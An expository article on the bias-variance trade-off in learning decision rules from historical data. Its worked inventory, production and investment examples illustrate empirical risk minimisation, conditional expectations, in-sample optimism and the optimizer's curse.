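# The Bias-Variance Trade-off in Learning Decision Rules from Historical Data

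## Decision rules and the records they are learned from

In statistics and machine learning, the bias-variance trade-off is the conflict between two kinds of error that arise when someone learns a rule from limited data. A rigid rule misses real patterns, while a flexible rule fits accidents of the particular data set. Bias is the gap between the best possible rule and the average of the rules that a learner would obtain from many samples of the same size. Variance is how much the learned rule changes from one such sample to another. Rigid rules tend to have high bias and low variance, and flexible rules the reverse, though there are exceptions.

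Statisticians originally formulated the trade-off for least-squares regression, where the task is to predict a number. It also arises where the task is to choose an action, see what happens, and choose again. Reppen and Soner (2022), in *Deep Empirical Risk Minimization in finance*, argue that it is inherent in all such problems, because the best action depends on an estimate of what will happen next, which the learner has to get from a finite record.

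### Stages and decision rules

A stage is a point at which the decision maker observes something or takes an action. The horizon, written T, is the number of stages in the problem. For example, each week a shop checks what it sold and what stock remains, then places an order. An investor sees the latest returns and divides their wealth among the available assets. A doctor measures a patient's condition, prescribes a treatment and observes the response, then measures and prescribes again if the patient needs further care.

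A decision rule, or policy, is a function from what the decision maker knows at the time to an action. "If fewer than ten units remain, order twenty" is a decision rule. It gives an answer for every situation that might come up, unlike a fixed plan. Medical statisticians call a series of such rules, one per stage, a dynamic treatment regime. In the two-stage version in *Dynamic Treatment Regimes Using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for Censored Outcomes*, the first rule chooses a treatment using the patient's initial measurements. The second rule uses the whole history up to that point, including the first treatment and how the patient responded to it.

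A usable rule can draw only on what has already happened, since the shop cannot base Monday's order on Thursday's demand. Rules that respect this limit are called adapted, and rules that also use the future are called anticipative. Nobody can follow an anticipative rule, but it is a useful benchmark. The best anticipative rule never does worse than the best adapted one, because using the future information is optional, and Reppen and Soner note that it does strictly better in all non-trivial problems. It is easy to break the limit by accident when working from finished records, because they show later events alongside earlier ones. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a typical case among the common misuses of patient data, in which an analyst enters a response measured after treatment as if it had been available beforehand.

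### Loss and empirical risk minimisation

We compare rules by their loss, a number that measures how badly a rule does in one particular course of events. For a shop placing a single order, *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (van der Haar, Willems and colleagues, 2026) assigns one cost to each unit of unmet demand and another to each unit left over.

Suppose the problem now runs for three weeks, in which customers ask for 6, 9 and 4 units. Each unit short costs 3, and each unsold unit stays on the shelf and costs 1 for every week it remains. A shop that orders 7 units every week has 1 left over in the first week, falls 1 short in the second and has 3 left over in the third, for a loss of 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. A shop that tops its shelf up to 9 units every week has 3 left over, then none, then 5, for a loss of 8. The steady order loses less here, but topping up might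 well do better if demand were different.

What matters is therefore the average over all the courses of events that could occur, each weighted by its probability. Write Z = (Z₁, …, Z_T) for the random events at the successive stages, a for a rule, and ℓ(a, Z) for the loss of that rule on those events. The expected loss is

v(a) = E[ℓ(a, Z)],

where E stands for the average over the true distribution of Z. Nobody knows this distribution. The learner has n recorded courses of events, Z⁽¹⁾ to Z⁽ⁿ⁾, and can compute the average loss on those:

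L(a) = (1/n) · [ℓ(a, Z⁽¹⁾) + … + ℓ(a, Z⁽ⁿ⁾)].

This average is called the in-sample loss when computed on the records used for learning, and the out-of-sample loss when computed on fresh records from the same source. With enough fresh records, the out-of-sample loss comes close to v(a).

The learner also needs a class of candidate rules. The class "order the same quantity every week" has one adjustable number, while a neural network that turns past demand into an order may have thousands. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the rule in the class with the lowest in-sample loss. Reppen and Soner show that many recent methods for training neural networks to invest or hedge amount to empirical risk minimisation. The regret of the chosen rule is its expected loss minus that of the best adapted rule.

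### Randomness that the decision maker does not affect

The three-week comparison assumed that customers would have asked for 6, 9 and 4 units whatever the shop had ordered. Random events that the decision maker's actions do not affect, such as demand here, are called exogenous. Stock on the shelf is not exogenous, but it can be calculated from orders and demand. One recorded path of demand is therefore enough to work out what any rule would have cost on that path, including rules that no shop has tried.

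Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, do this on a large scale at Amazon. Their simulator replays historical demand, prices and delivery times, and recomputes orders, arrivals and stock under a different ordering rule. Similarly, Reppen and Soner point out that an investor who trades in small amounts does not move the market, and so can use past returns to work out what another strategy would have earned. A fund large enough to move prices could not do so with the same confidence.

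Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in a year-long randomised deployment covering about 20,000 products. They checked whether the supposedly exogenous quantities differed between products under the new ordering rule and the rest. They found no detectable difference in prices or costs, but small and statistically significant differences in demand and delivery times, so the assumption held only approximately for this retailer.

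Replay is also difficult because, as van der Haar and colleagues stress, companies often record sales rather than demand. If a shop stocked 7 units and sold all 7, we can't tell from its books whether an eighth customer came in, so we don't know what stocking 9 would have cost. Replay needs a record, or at least a good estimate, of what customers wanted.

The doctor's records are less informative, because a treatment changes the patient's later condition and the file shows only what followed the treatment given, not what would have followed another. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (2025) draws this contrast: the value of a decision nobody took cannot be read directly from such logged data.

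### What counts as one record

In a problem with several stages, one record is a whole path (Z₁, …, Z_T), not a single day or week. In *Mean-Field Generalisation Bounds for Learning Controls in Stochastic Environments*, Baros, Cohen and Reisinger (2025) explicitly assume that the paths are independent of one another, but not that the steps within a path are. The number n in the formula for in-sample loss counts paths.

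This can greatly shrink a data set. Ten years of daily prices contain about 2,520 trading days, but only ten separate paths for an investor whose problem runs over one year, and one path if the problem runs over the full decade. Starting a new one-year path on every trading day would produce many more, but neighbouring paths would share nearly all their days and add little new information.

Sometimes the problem can be split into single days, each of which is a separate record. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan, 2025) derives its formulas for such a case, in which a trader's signals and returns are independent from one day to the next.

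Shops can also pool records across products. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, observe that many studies train an ordering rule on many simulated demand paths for one product, whereas a real company has a single path for each product. They therefore train one rule on data from many products. Pooling helps a great deal, but products share holidays and recessions, so 20,000 products presumably provide rather fewer than 20,000 independent records. For comparison, Reppen and Soner used 100,000 simulated paths in experiments with only two stages.

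### Conditional expectation and the sources of loss

The expectation of a quantity is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A conditional expectation is the same average restricted to the outcomes consistent with the observations so far. Suppose demand over two weeks can follow only four paths, each with probability one quarter.

| Path | Demand in week 1 | Demand in week 2 | Expected week 2 demand, given week 1 |
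|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| D | 20 | 22 | 18 |

Before week 1, the expected demand in week 2 is 14. If 10 customers come in week 1, only paths A and B remain possible and the expected demand falls to 10. If 20 customers come, it rises to 18. Like a decision rule, the conditional expectation is thus a function of the shop's observations so far.

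Suppose the shop starts week 2 with an empty shelf and chooses that week's order after seeing week 1, and the loss is the squared gap between order and demand. The best adapted rule is then to order the conditional expectation of week 2 demand given week 1. For other losses, the best rule uses a different summary of future demand. If each missing unit costs 3 and each leftover unit costs 1, van der Haar and colleagues' formula gives the order that covers demand three times out of four.

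Ordering 10 or 18, as the table suggests, misses demand by 2 units on paths A and B and by 4 on paths C and D, for an expected loss of 10. No adapted rule can do better, so this part of the loss is due to chance and does not count as regret.

Suppose the manager insists on ordering the same amount whatever happened in week 1. The best such order is 14, with an expected loss of 26. The additional 16 is approximation error, which arises because the class of rules is too narrow, and more data would not reduce it. Researchers sometimes accept this error knowingly. *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (2025) measures regret only against the best rule in its chosen class and treats the gap between that rule and the best rule of all as a separate term. It argues that simple ordering rules have a long record of coming close to the optimum, and that learning from a modest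 sample requires some limit on complexity anyway.

Learning from a small sample adds a further loss, called the estimation error. Suppose the shop's entire history consists of paths A and D. If the shop may choose a different order for each first week and uses empirical risk minimisation, it will order 8 after a week of 10 and 22 after a week of 20. The in-sample loss is zero, but the expected loss is 20. The regret is therefore 10, all of it because the shop has seen only two of the four paths. The manager with the constant order would choose 15 from the same history, with an in-sample loss of 49 and an expected loss of 27. Of that manager's regret of 17, 16 comes from the narrow class and 1 from the small sample.

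The flexible rule has the lower regret here, but it would not if demand in week 2 strayed 6 units either way from its conditional expectation. With the same two paths, its regret would then be 36, and the constant order's would be 16.

### Why a good record in-sample proves little

If a rule is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its in-sample loss is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss, and if the estimation error is symmetrically distributed, the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Empirical risk minimisation instead uses the data to choose the rule with the lowest in-sample loss. That loss may be low because the rule is good or because the rule happens to suit these particular records. The chosen rule's in-sample loss therefore tends to understate its expected loss, and the gap is likely to be larger when there are more rules to choose from.

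*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) quantifies this for investors. It measures performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. If a researcher tries ten independent strategies on one year of data, and all ten have a true ratio of zero, the best will still have an in-sample ratio of about 1.57 on average. Longer histories reduce this error, but slowly. With five years of data, trying 45 such strategies is enough for the best to have an expected in-sample ratio of 1.

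Fitting coefficients inflates in-sample profit, just as trying out strategies does. In the model of Jacquier and colleagues, each fitted coefficient equals the true one plus an error caused by noise in the training days. When the rule trades on those same days, the error and the noise are correlated, and their product adds to the profit. On new days they are unrelated, so this extra profit averages zero. In the standardised version of the model, the average daily profit in-sample is too high by the number of coefficients divided by the number of training days.

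They also compared two rules for trading twelve commodity futures, one with 444 coefficients and one with 3. On real prices, the larger rule's Sharpe ratio fell from 3.6 in-sample to 0.3 out-of-sample, while the smaller rule's fell from 0.7 to 0.5. In markets simulated from the 444-coefficient model itself, the larger rule's ratio also fell, from 8.2 in-sample to 3.1 out-of-sample, but it still far outperformed the smaller rule, whose ratio fell from 0.9 to 0.6. The smaller rule had too few coefficients to capture the additional patterns, which were real in the simulated markets by construction. The comparison on real prices uses a single price history, so the gap between 0.3 and 0.5 may be partly due to luck, though the fall from 3.6 to 0.3 is much harder to explain by luck.

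## Regression as a two-stage planning problem

Under squared loss, the shop with four possible demand paths did best by ordering the conditional expectation of the coming week's demand. That rule is best for any distribution of demand with a finite variance, and the proof is short. Reppen and Soner use a small production problem to show that finding the rule is the same task as least-squares regression. They then claim that something similar is true of every problem with several stages.

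### The production problem

A producer receives early orders Z₁, decides how much to make, and then receives the remaining orders Z₂. There is no stock at the start and no chance to make more later. The production rule is a function a(Z₁), and Z₁ + Z₂ − a(Z₁) is the shortage at the end, or the surplus if the number is negative. If the loss is the square of this gap, the expected loss is

v(a) = E[(Z₁ + Z₂ − a(Z₁))²].

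A statistician who uses least squares to predict total demand from early orders minimises this same quantity. The producer's problem differs only in that production cannot be negative, which makes no difference if demand cannot be negative either.

The problem is a variation on an example in *A data-driven approach to multi-stage stochastic linear optimization* (Bertsimas, Shtern and Sturt, 2018). In that example, the supplier can produce twice, at $1 per unit after seeing the preorders and at $2 per unit once the regular orders are in, and has to meet all demand. This difference changes the best rule.

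### Why the conditional expectation is best

Write Y for total demand, Z₁ + Z₂, and m(Z₁) for its conditional expectation E[Y | Z₁]. Adding and subtracting m(Z₁) splits the gap into two parts:

Y − a(Z₁) = [Y − m(Z₁)] + [m(Z₁) − a(Z₁)].

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. Now fix a value of Z₁. The second bracket becomes a constant, while the first averages zero, because m(Z₁) is by definition the average of Y for that value of Z₁. The product therefore averages zero for every value of Z₁, and so it averages zero overall. This leaves

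v(a) = E[(Y − m(Z₁))²] + E[(m(Z₁) − a(Z₁))²].

The first term does not depend on the rule a, so the producer cannot change it. The second is zero if the producer makes m(Z₁) and positive for any rule that differs from it with positive probability. The best adapted rule is therefore a(Z₁) = E[Z₁ + Z₂ | Z₁], and the regret of any other rule is its mean squared distance from this one.

The proof relies on the rule being adapted in only one step, where it treats a(Z₁) as constant given Z₁. An anticipative rule would also vary with Z₂, so the product of the brackets need not average to zero. Such a rule could set production equal to Y and have no loss.

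### A worked example

Suppose early orders Z₁, measured in thousands of units, are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Later orders are Z₂ = 1 + Z₁ + e, where e is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, independently of Z₁. Total demand is then 1 + 2Z₁ + e, and the best rule is to produce 1 + 2Z₁. Each early order raises production by two units, one to fill that order and one to meet the additional later demand it predicts.

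| Rule | Production | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best adapted rule | 1 + 2Z₁ | 0.25 |
| Early orders plus the average of later orders | 1.5 + Z₁ | 0.333 |
| Same amount whatever the early orders | 2 | 0.583 |
| Best anticipative rule | Z₁ + Z₂ | 0 |

The best adapted rule misses by 0.5 every time, so its loss is 0.25. A producer who ignores Z₁ does best to make 2, the average demand. That rule differs from the best one by 2Z₁ − 1, whose mean square is 1/3, so its loss is 0.25 + 0.333 = 0.583. The second rule in the table, a plausible mistake, fills all the early orders but ignores what they imply about later ones. It differs from the best rule by Z₁ − 0.5, so its regret is 1/12, or 0.083.

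All these figures are for a producer who knows how demand behaves. In practice the producer would have to estimate the 1 and the 2 in the best rule from past products, which adds further error.

### How the loss changes the answer

The supplier in the earlier example pays $1 for a unit made early and $2 for a unit made late. Suppose the supplier makes x units early and total demand is Y. If x is less than Y, the total cost is x + 2(Y − x), which equals Y + (Y − x). Otherwise, the cost is x, which equals Y + (x − Y). In both cases the cost is Y + |Y − x|. The supplier cannot influence Y, so the problem is to minimise the expected absolute gap between early production and demand.

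Making one more unit early saves $1 if demand exceeds x and wastes $1 if it does not. The extra unit is worth making as long as demand is more likely than not to exceed x. The supplier should therefore stop at the conditional median, the level that demand is as likely to exceed as to fall below.

In the worked example, demand for a given Z₁ is either 0.5 + 2Z₁ or 1.5 + 2Z₁, with equal probability. Every production level from the lower figure to the upper one is a median of demand and has the same expected cost. Averaged over Z₁, that cost is $2,500, of which $2,000 is for demand itself and $500 is for the gap between production and demand. Producing the mean therefore has zero regret, but so does always producing 0.5 more than the mean. This shows that regret need not equal mean squared distance when the loss is absolute rather than squared.

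Now let late production cost $4 instead of $2. A unit short then costs an extra $3, and a unit left over still wastes $1. One more early unit is worth making as long as

3 · P(Y > x | Z₁) > 1 · P(Y ≤ x | Z₁),

that is, as long as the probability that x covers demand is below 3/4. The best choice is the 75% quantile, the level that covers demand three times out of four. In general, if a unit short costs c and a unit left over costs d, the best choice is the quantile at c/(c + d).

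In the example, the 75% quantile is 1.5 + 2Z₁. Making this amount meets demand exactly half the time and leaves 1 unit over the other half, for an expected cost of 0.5 on top of the unavoidable cost of demand. Making the mean, 1 + 2Z₁, leaves the supplier 0.5 short half the time and 0.5 over the other half, for an expected extra cost of (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.0, twice as much. Because e has only two possible values, the upper level is the best choice whenever the shortage cost is above the leftover cost. If e were normal with the same standard deviation of 0.5, the best amount would change more smoothly with the costs, and the 75% quantile would be about 1.34 + 2Z₁.

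A well-informed forecaster can look worse than a careless one when the loss doesn't match the forecast. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset value that is usually small and occasionally very large. One forecaster knew the true process and reported the conditional mean every day. Another always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the informed forecaster had a lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but a slightly higher average absolute error, 0.97 against 0.96. If the informed forecaster had reported the conditional median, which in this simulation is less than half the mean, the average absolute error would have been 0.86.

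The same problem may well affect demand planning. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected, 44% to 52% of respondents judged forecasts by absolute percentage error, which divides the error by the actual outcome. This measure favours low forecasts, because a given miss counts for more when the outcome is small. A company that trained its forecasters on this measure and then produced the amount they forecast would tend to run short.

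The conditional mean is still the best choice for some losses other than the squared one. Take any convex function φ and define the loss from choosing x when the outcome is y as

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

S(x, y) is the height of φ at y above its tangent line at x. Statisticians call it a Bregman loss. Setting φ(y) = y² gives the squared loss, and φ(y) = −log y gives a loss that financial economists regularly use to judge variance forecasts, according to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026). For any Bregman loss, the expected loss of x exceeds that of the mean m by S(x, m), which is never negative, so the mean is always a best choice. The production proof is the special case in which S(x, m) is the squared distance. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005) also proves the converse, that under mild conditions no other losses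 make the mean the best choice for every distribution.

This is quite restrictive for a producer. If the loss depends only on the gap between production and demand, the only Bregman loss is the squared loss, up to a constant factor. (The derivative of S with respect to x is φ″(x)(x − y), which depends on the gap alone only if φ″ is constant.) The mean may still be optimal under other losses for particular distributions. For example, if demand is symmetric around its mean, the mean is optimal under any symmetric convex penalty on the gap.

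### When a point forecast is enough

A producer with squared loss can plan as if demand were certain to equal its conditional mean, and the supplier, with costs of 3 and 1, can plan as if demand were certain to equal its 75% quantile. Each needs only one number for each value of Z₁. *Forecasting Outside the Box* (Homem-de-Mello, Valencia and colleagues, 2024) proves that the same is true of a large class of two-stage problems, in which someone makes a decision, sees the outcome, and then pays for the cheapest correction. The available corrections and their prices must be fixed in advance, so that only quantities such as demand are random. Under mild further conditions, there is always a single scenario that leads to an optimal first decision when the planner treats it as certain.

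The scenario need not be possible. When late production costs $2, the supplier can plan for a demand of exactly 1 + 2Z₁, even though demand is always 0.5 above or below that level. The theorem also does not directly help in finding the scenario, because one would have to solve the problem first. Homem-de-Mello and colleagues construct the scenario from the optimal decision, roughly as the demand that this decision would meet exactly.

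They use the result to justify fitting a forecasting function to past data and judging it by the cost of the resulting decisions rather than by its accuracy, since a suitable forecast exists for each value of the available information. They also see it as some support for the practice of electricity system operators, who plan for a single demand forecast after deliberately adding a bias to it. The theorem implies that the right bias would make this as good as planning with the whole distribution, but it does not specify that bias.

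Homem-de-Mello and colleagues explicitly exclude problems with random prices or returns, and an investment example shows why. In *Sufficient Decision Proxies for Decision-Focused Learning*, Schutte, Veviurko and colleagues (2025) consider an investor who divides wealth between a bank account paying 5% and shares whose return is equally likely to be anything between −100% and +170%. The investor wants to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, which determines growth over many years. The best division puts about 46.5% in the bank and the rest in shares, for an expected log growth of about 0.124 a year. With everything in the bank it is 0.049, and with everything in shares it is slightly negative.

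No point forecast of the share return leads to the best division. An investor who treats the forecast as certain puts all the money into shares if it is above 5% and all of it into the bank if it is below 5%. At exactly 5% the investor is indifferent, so there is no reason to choose 46.5% over any other figure. The mixture is better only because the return is uncertain, and a point forecast leaves out that uncertainty.

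Schutte and colleagues also found a counterexample among problems with fixed corrections and fixed prices. A buyer will need either one unit each of two items or nothing at all, with equal probability. Each item costs 4 singly, and a bundle of both costs 7. Once the need is clear, the buyer can get 3 back for returning an item bought singly, or buy a missing item for 7. Buying both items singly costs 8 if they are needed and 2 after returns if they are not, for an average of 5. The bundle costs 7 either way. But a buyer certain of needing both items would choose the bundle, and one certain of needing neither would buy nothing, so no point forecast leads to the best purchase.

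They explain that the earlier proof assumes the planner can freely forecast every constant in the correction stage. Here one of those constants is certain, because the buyer can return only what it bought singly. They also show that a suitable point forecast is guaranteed to exist if every decision open to the planner is the best response to some fully known outcome. The supplier's problem meets this condition, since any production level is the best response to a demand of exactly that size.

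### Dynamic programming and later decisions

Reppen and Soner concede that the link with regression may be less explicit in more complex models, but maintain that it is "always inherent to the problem". Their argument rests on dynamic programming, the standard method of solving a multi-stage problem by working backwards from the last stage. Let Hₜ stand for everything known at stage t, including past demand and current stock, and let Vₜ(Hₜ) be the lowest expected cost from stage t onwards. Bertsimas and McCord (2019), in *From Predictions to Prescriptions in Multistage Optimization Problems*, give a recursion that amounts to

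Vₜ(Hₜ) = minₐ { cₜ(a) + E[Vₜ₊₁(Hₜ₊₁) | Hₜ, a] },

where cₜ(a) is the immediate cost of action a. The second part is a conditional expectation. It is the average cost of the rest of the problem, given present knowledge and this action, if every later action is the best available.

Several established methods explicitly estimate this quantity by regression. One version of Bertsimas and McCord's method uses nearest-neighbour regression, averaging the future costs computed from the past cases most similar to the present one. Reppen, Soner and Tissot-Daguette (2022), in *Deep Stochastic Optimization in Finance*, point to the regression methods that Longstaff and Schwartz, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, developed for options that the holder can exercise on any of several dates. These methods have become standard in the industry.

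But unlike total demand in the producer's regression, which is recorded for each past product whatever the producer did, the future cost V is not in the record, because it depends on what the decision maker will do later. Suppose someone holds a contract that they can cash in once, for 10.5 today, for 8 or 12 tomorrow, or for 7 or 13 the day after. The two payoffs on each later day are equally likely, and the days are independent. The best plan for later is to accept 12 tomorrow but turn down 8, since waiting one more day brings 10 on average. Waiting today is then worth (12 + 10)/2 = 11, so the holder should wait. If the holder were going to accept whatever came tomorrow, waiting would be worth only 10, and it would be better to cash in now. The quantity to estimate therefore depends on the holder's later plan, even though the history of payoffs is the same.

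Replacing the future with a point prediction does not avoid the difficulty. A holder who correctly predicted a mean payoff of 10 for both tomorrow and the day after would cash in for 10.5 rather than wait. Waiting is valuable because the holder can react to tomorrow's payoff. Bertsimas and McCord warn more generally that solving a multi-stage problem with predicted values in place of uncertain ones can lead to inadequate decisions.

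In this example, a larger error also doesn't necessarily cause a larger loss. The holder chooses between cashing in and waiting, and the choice depends only on whether they estimate that waiting is worth more than 10.5. A holder who overestimates the value of waiting as 15 still waits and loses nothing, while one who estimates it as 10.4 is much closer to the true value but cashes in and gives up 0.5 on average. In the production problem, regret was the mean squared distance from the best rule, so a better regression always meant a better decision. Here, a method could reduce its mean squared error and still make worse decisions if its remaining errors were concentrated near the point where the choice changes.

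Even a continuous action need not be a mean. In one of Reppen and Soner's examples, an investor with risk aversion λ chooses how much to put into an asset whose return is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. With the utility function they use and an interest rate of zero, the best amount is μ/(λs²). Doubling the standard deviation cuts this amount to a quarter, even if the mean return stays the same. A regression that predicted the mean return perfectly would therefore not be enough to choose the amount, because the investor also needs to know the standard deviation.

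So "inherent" seems right if it means that the best action always depends on conditional expectations, which the learner has to estimate. This does not mean that every multi-stage problem is a least-squares regression, or that the simple formula for regret carries over. In the investment example, the second return is independent of the first, so the best rule ignores the first return. An investor who knew this would have to estimate only a mean and a variance, but one who did not would have to judge from the data whether the first return matters, and a short history could easily make it look as though it does.

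## How a finite sample makes a learned rule err

In the production example, the best rule is to make 1 + 2Z₁, and a producer who knew this would have no regret. A producer who has only records of past products must estimate the rule from them, and would have arrived at a different rule if those products had sold differently. The expected loss of the learned rule therefore depends partly on which sample the producer happens to have. Its average over all the samples the producer might have had can be split into three parts.

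### Noise, bias and variance

Let D be a sample of n records, a_D the rule learned from it, and ā the average of the learned rules over all samples of that size. If many producers each learned a rule from their own n records, ā(Z₁) would be the average amount they would make for a given Z₁.

Under squared loss, the expected loss of any particular rule is the unavoidable part, E[(Y − m)²], plus the rule's mean squared distance from the conditional expectation m. Adding and subtracting ā splits that distance:

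a_D − m = [a_D − ā] + [ā − m].

For a fixed Z₁, the second bracket is the same for every sample, and the first averages zero over samples because ā is the average of the a_D. The product of the brackets therefore averages zero, and squaring leaves

average expected loss = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(ā − m)²] + E[(a_D − ā)²].

The three terms are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. The producer cannot reduce the noise, so the average regret is the squared bias plus the variance. The formula holds for new products, whose demand is independent of the sample, but not for the records in D, because the rule was fitted to them.

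*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) brought this decomposition into machine learning, treating neural networks as a method of regression. It describes two extreme learners. One ignores the data and always gives the same answer, so it has no variance but probably a large bias. The other draws a curve through every data point. At those points it has no bias, but its variance is as large as the noise because it reproduces the error in each observation. A small network tends towards the first extreme and a large one towards the second.

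### A producer with a hundred records

Suppose the producer doesn't know that demand rises in a straight line with early orders. They divide the range of early orders, from 0 to 1, into K equal bins. For each new product, they make a quantity equal to the average total demand of the past products in the same bin. With 100 records and 5 bins, a new product with early orders of 0.07 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.2, so the producer makes the average demand of the 20 past products in that bin. The figures below are calculated for this invented example, not taken from a study, and assume that each bin contains exactly n/K records.

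Bias arises because the producer makes the same amount throughout a bin. In a bin with centre c, that amount is 1 + 2c on average, while the best amount is 1 + 2Z₁, so the gap is 2(c − Z₁). Within the bin, Z₁ is spread evenly over a width of 1/K, so its variance is 1/(12K²). The mean square of the gap is four times this, so the squared bias is 1/(3K²).

Variance arises because the bin average depends on which products are in the bin. Within a bin, products' total demand has a variance of 1/4 from e, plus 1/(3K²) from differences in early orders. Averaging n/K records divides this sum by n/K, so the bin average has a variance of (K/n)(1/4 + 1/(3K²)).

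The expected in-sample loss is lower than the variance of demand within a bin, because the records in a bin lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. For N records, the expected mean squared distance from their average is 1 − 1/N times the true variance. With n/K records in each bin, the expected in-sample loss is therefore (1 − K/n)(1/4 + 1/(3K²)).

For n = 100, the formulas give the following.

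| Bins (K) | Squared bias | Variance | Regret | Expected loss | In-sample loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.006 | 0.339 | 0.589 | 0.578 |
| 5 | 0.0133 | 0.0132 | 0.0265 | 0.277 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.0033 | 0.0253 | 0.0287 | 0.279 | 0.228 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 |

With one bin, the producer ignores early orders, and nearly all the regret is bias. With 100 bins, they copy the demand for the single past product in the bin, including its random part e, so the expected loss is twice the noise. (Rules that fit every record exactly do not always do this badly.) Between 5 and 10 bins, the regret hardly changes because the fall in squared bias roughly offsets the rise in variance. The producer doesn't need the exact optimum, but using 1 or 100 bins multiplies the regret by about ten.

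To find the best number of bins, drop the smallest term, 1/(3Kn). The regret is then about

1/(3K²) + K/(4n),

which is lowest when K³ = 8n/3. For 100 records this gives about 6.4 bins and a regret of about 0.025. The best K grows as the cube root of n, so a producer with eight times as many records should use twice as many bins, and would have about a quarter of the regret. At the best K, the variance is twice the squared bias, so balancing the trade-off does not mean making the two equal.

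The best K also depends on the noise. If later orders strayed 1 unit either way instead of 0.5, the best K for 100 records would be about 4. A producer with more erratic demand should therefore use a coarser rule, even if the underlying pattern is the same.

Fitting a straight line would work much better here than any number of bins, because the best rule is a straight line. The line has two coefficients, so its regret is about 2 × 0.25/100 = 0.005, a fifth of the regret with the best bins. If the true relation were curved, the line would have a bias that no amount of data could remove, while the bins would fit the curve given enough data. With few records the line might still be the better choice, since, as Geman and colleagues point out, a method that assumes a particular form can beat one that doesn't on a small sample, even when the assumption is wrong.

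In the bin example, the average of the learned rules is also the best rule in the class, so the squared bias equals the approximation error and the variance equals the estimation error. This is not true of every class. If a producer could make only 1 or 3 units, for example, the average of the rules learned from different samples might well be 2, which is not in the class.

Geman and colleagues were pessimistic about flexible methods for hard problems such as vision, because they expected the variance to be too high without enormous samples. But they also describe a success at General Motors, which had 470 records of engine castings with 80 process variables. No single variable was much use for predicting which castings would be scrapped. A decision-tree method, which divides records into cells much like the producer's bins but chooses the boundaries from the data, identified settings that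 cut the scrap rate by over 75%. Geman and colleagues attribute this partly to the statistician, who modified the method to suit the production process.

In their own experiments on artificial data, larger networks had lower bias and higher variance, as expected, but the results on handwritten digits were more complicated. Measuring bias or variance requires many samples from the same source, so a producer with a single set of 100 records can't directly see how much the learned rule would have changed with another set.

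### Why the chosen rule looks better than it is

The in-sample loss in the table falls to zero, so a producer who chose K by that column would pick 100 bins. Even with 10 bins, the in-sample loss is 0.228, which is below the noise of 0.25 and lower than the expected loss of any adapted rule.

The best rule with K bins has an expected loss of s = 1/4 + 1/(3K²). The learned rule has an average expected loss of (1 + K/n)s, but its average in-sample loss is only (1 − K/n)s. With 10 bins, these losses are 0.253, 0.279 and 0.228. On average, the in-sample loss therefore makes the learned rule look better than the best K-bin rule, when it is actually worse by the same amount.

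This optimism is general, although the exact symmetry is special to this example. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, prove that the in-sample minimum is, on average, no higher than the lowest expected loss in the class. On any sample, the lowest in-sample loss is at most the in-sample loss of the rule with the lowest expected loss. That rule doesn't depend on the sample, so its average in-sample loss equals its expected loss. The argument works for any class of rules and any loss with a finite mean.

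Mak and colleagues attribute the result to "inside information", because the optimiser has to account only for the events in the sample, whereas the real decision maker has to prepare for all possible events. They also prove that an additional record never lowers the expected in-sample minimum. With five bins, for example, the expected minimum rises from 0.132 for 10 records to 0.250 for 100, and it approaches 0.263 as the sample grows.

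Mak and colleagues use this bias to bound how much a better choice from the same class could reduce the loss. The in-sample minimum, averaged over many samples, underestimates the loss of the best rule in the class, while the average loss of any chosen rule on fresh records is at least as high as the best rule's. The best rule's loss therefore lies between these two averages, and the gap between them is the bound. In the 10-bin case the gap is 0.279 − 0.228 = 0.051, about twice the actual shortfall. But the method needs many samples (Mak and colleagues used 30 in their main tests), which are easy to get from a simulator and hard to get from 100 real records. Splitting the records would make each sample smaller and so loosen the bound. The bound also doesn't measure approximation error, since it compares the rule only with others in its class.

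The same effect arises whenever someone compares options using imperfect estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave it its name. Suppose two projects are equally valuable and an analyst estimates the value of each with an independent standard normal error. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two exceeds the true value by an average of 1/√π, or about 0.56. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for larger numbers of equal options: 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Bailey and colleagues' 1.57 for ten worthless trading strategies approximates the last figure.

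When the options differ in value, the curse is weaker but persists even when the choice is reliable. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to that paper gives figures for three options with equally spaced true values, each estimated with a standard error of 1. If neighbouring options differ by 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error. If they differ by 2, the analyst picks the best one 92% of the time, and the average overestimate is still 0.21.

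An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to overestimate its value, but less so when the estimates' errors are positively correlated. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the analyst overestimates the chosen option by 0.5 units on average. If both errors always have the same sign, the average overestimate is zero.

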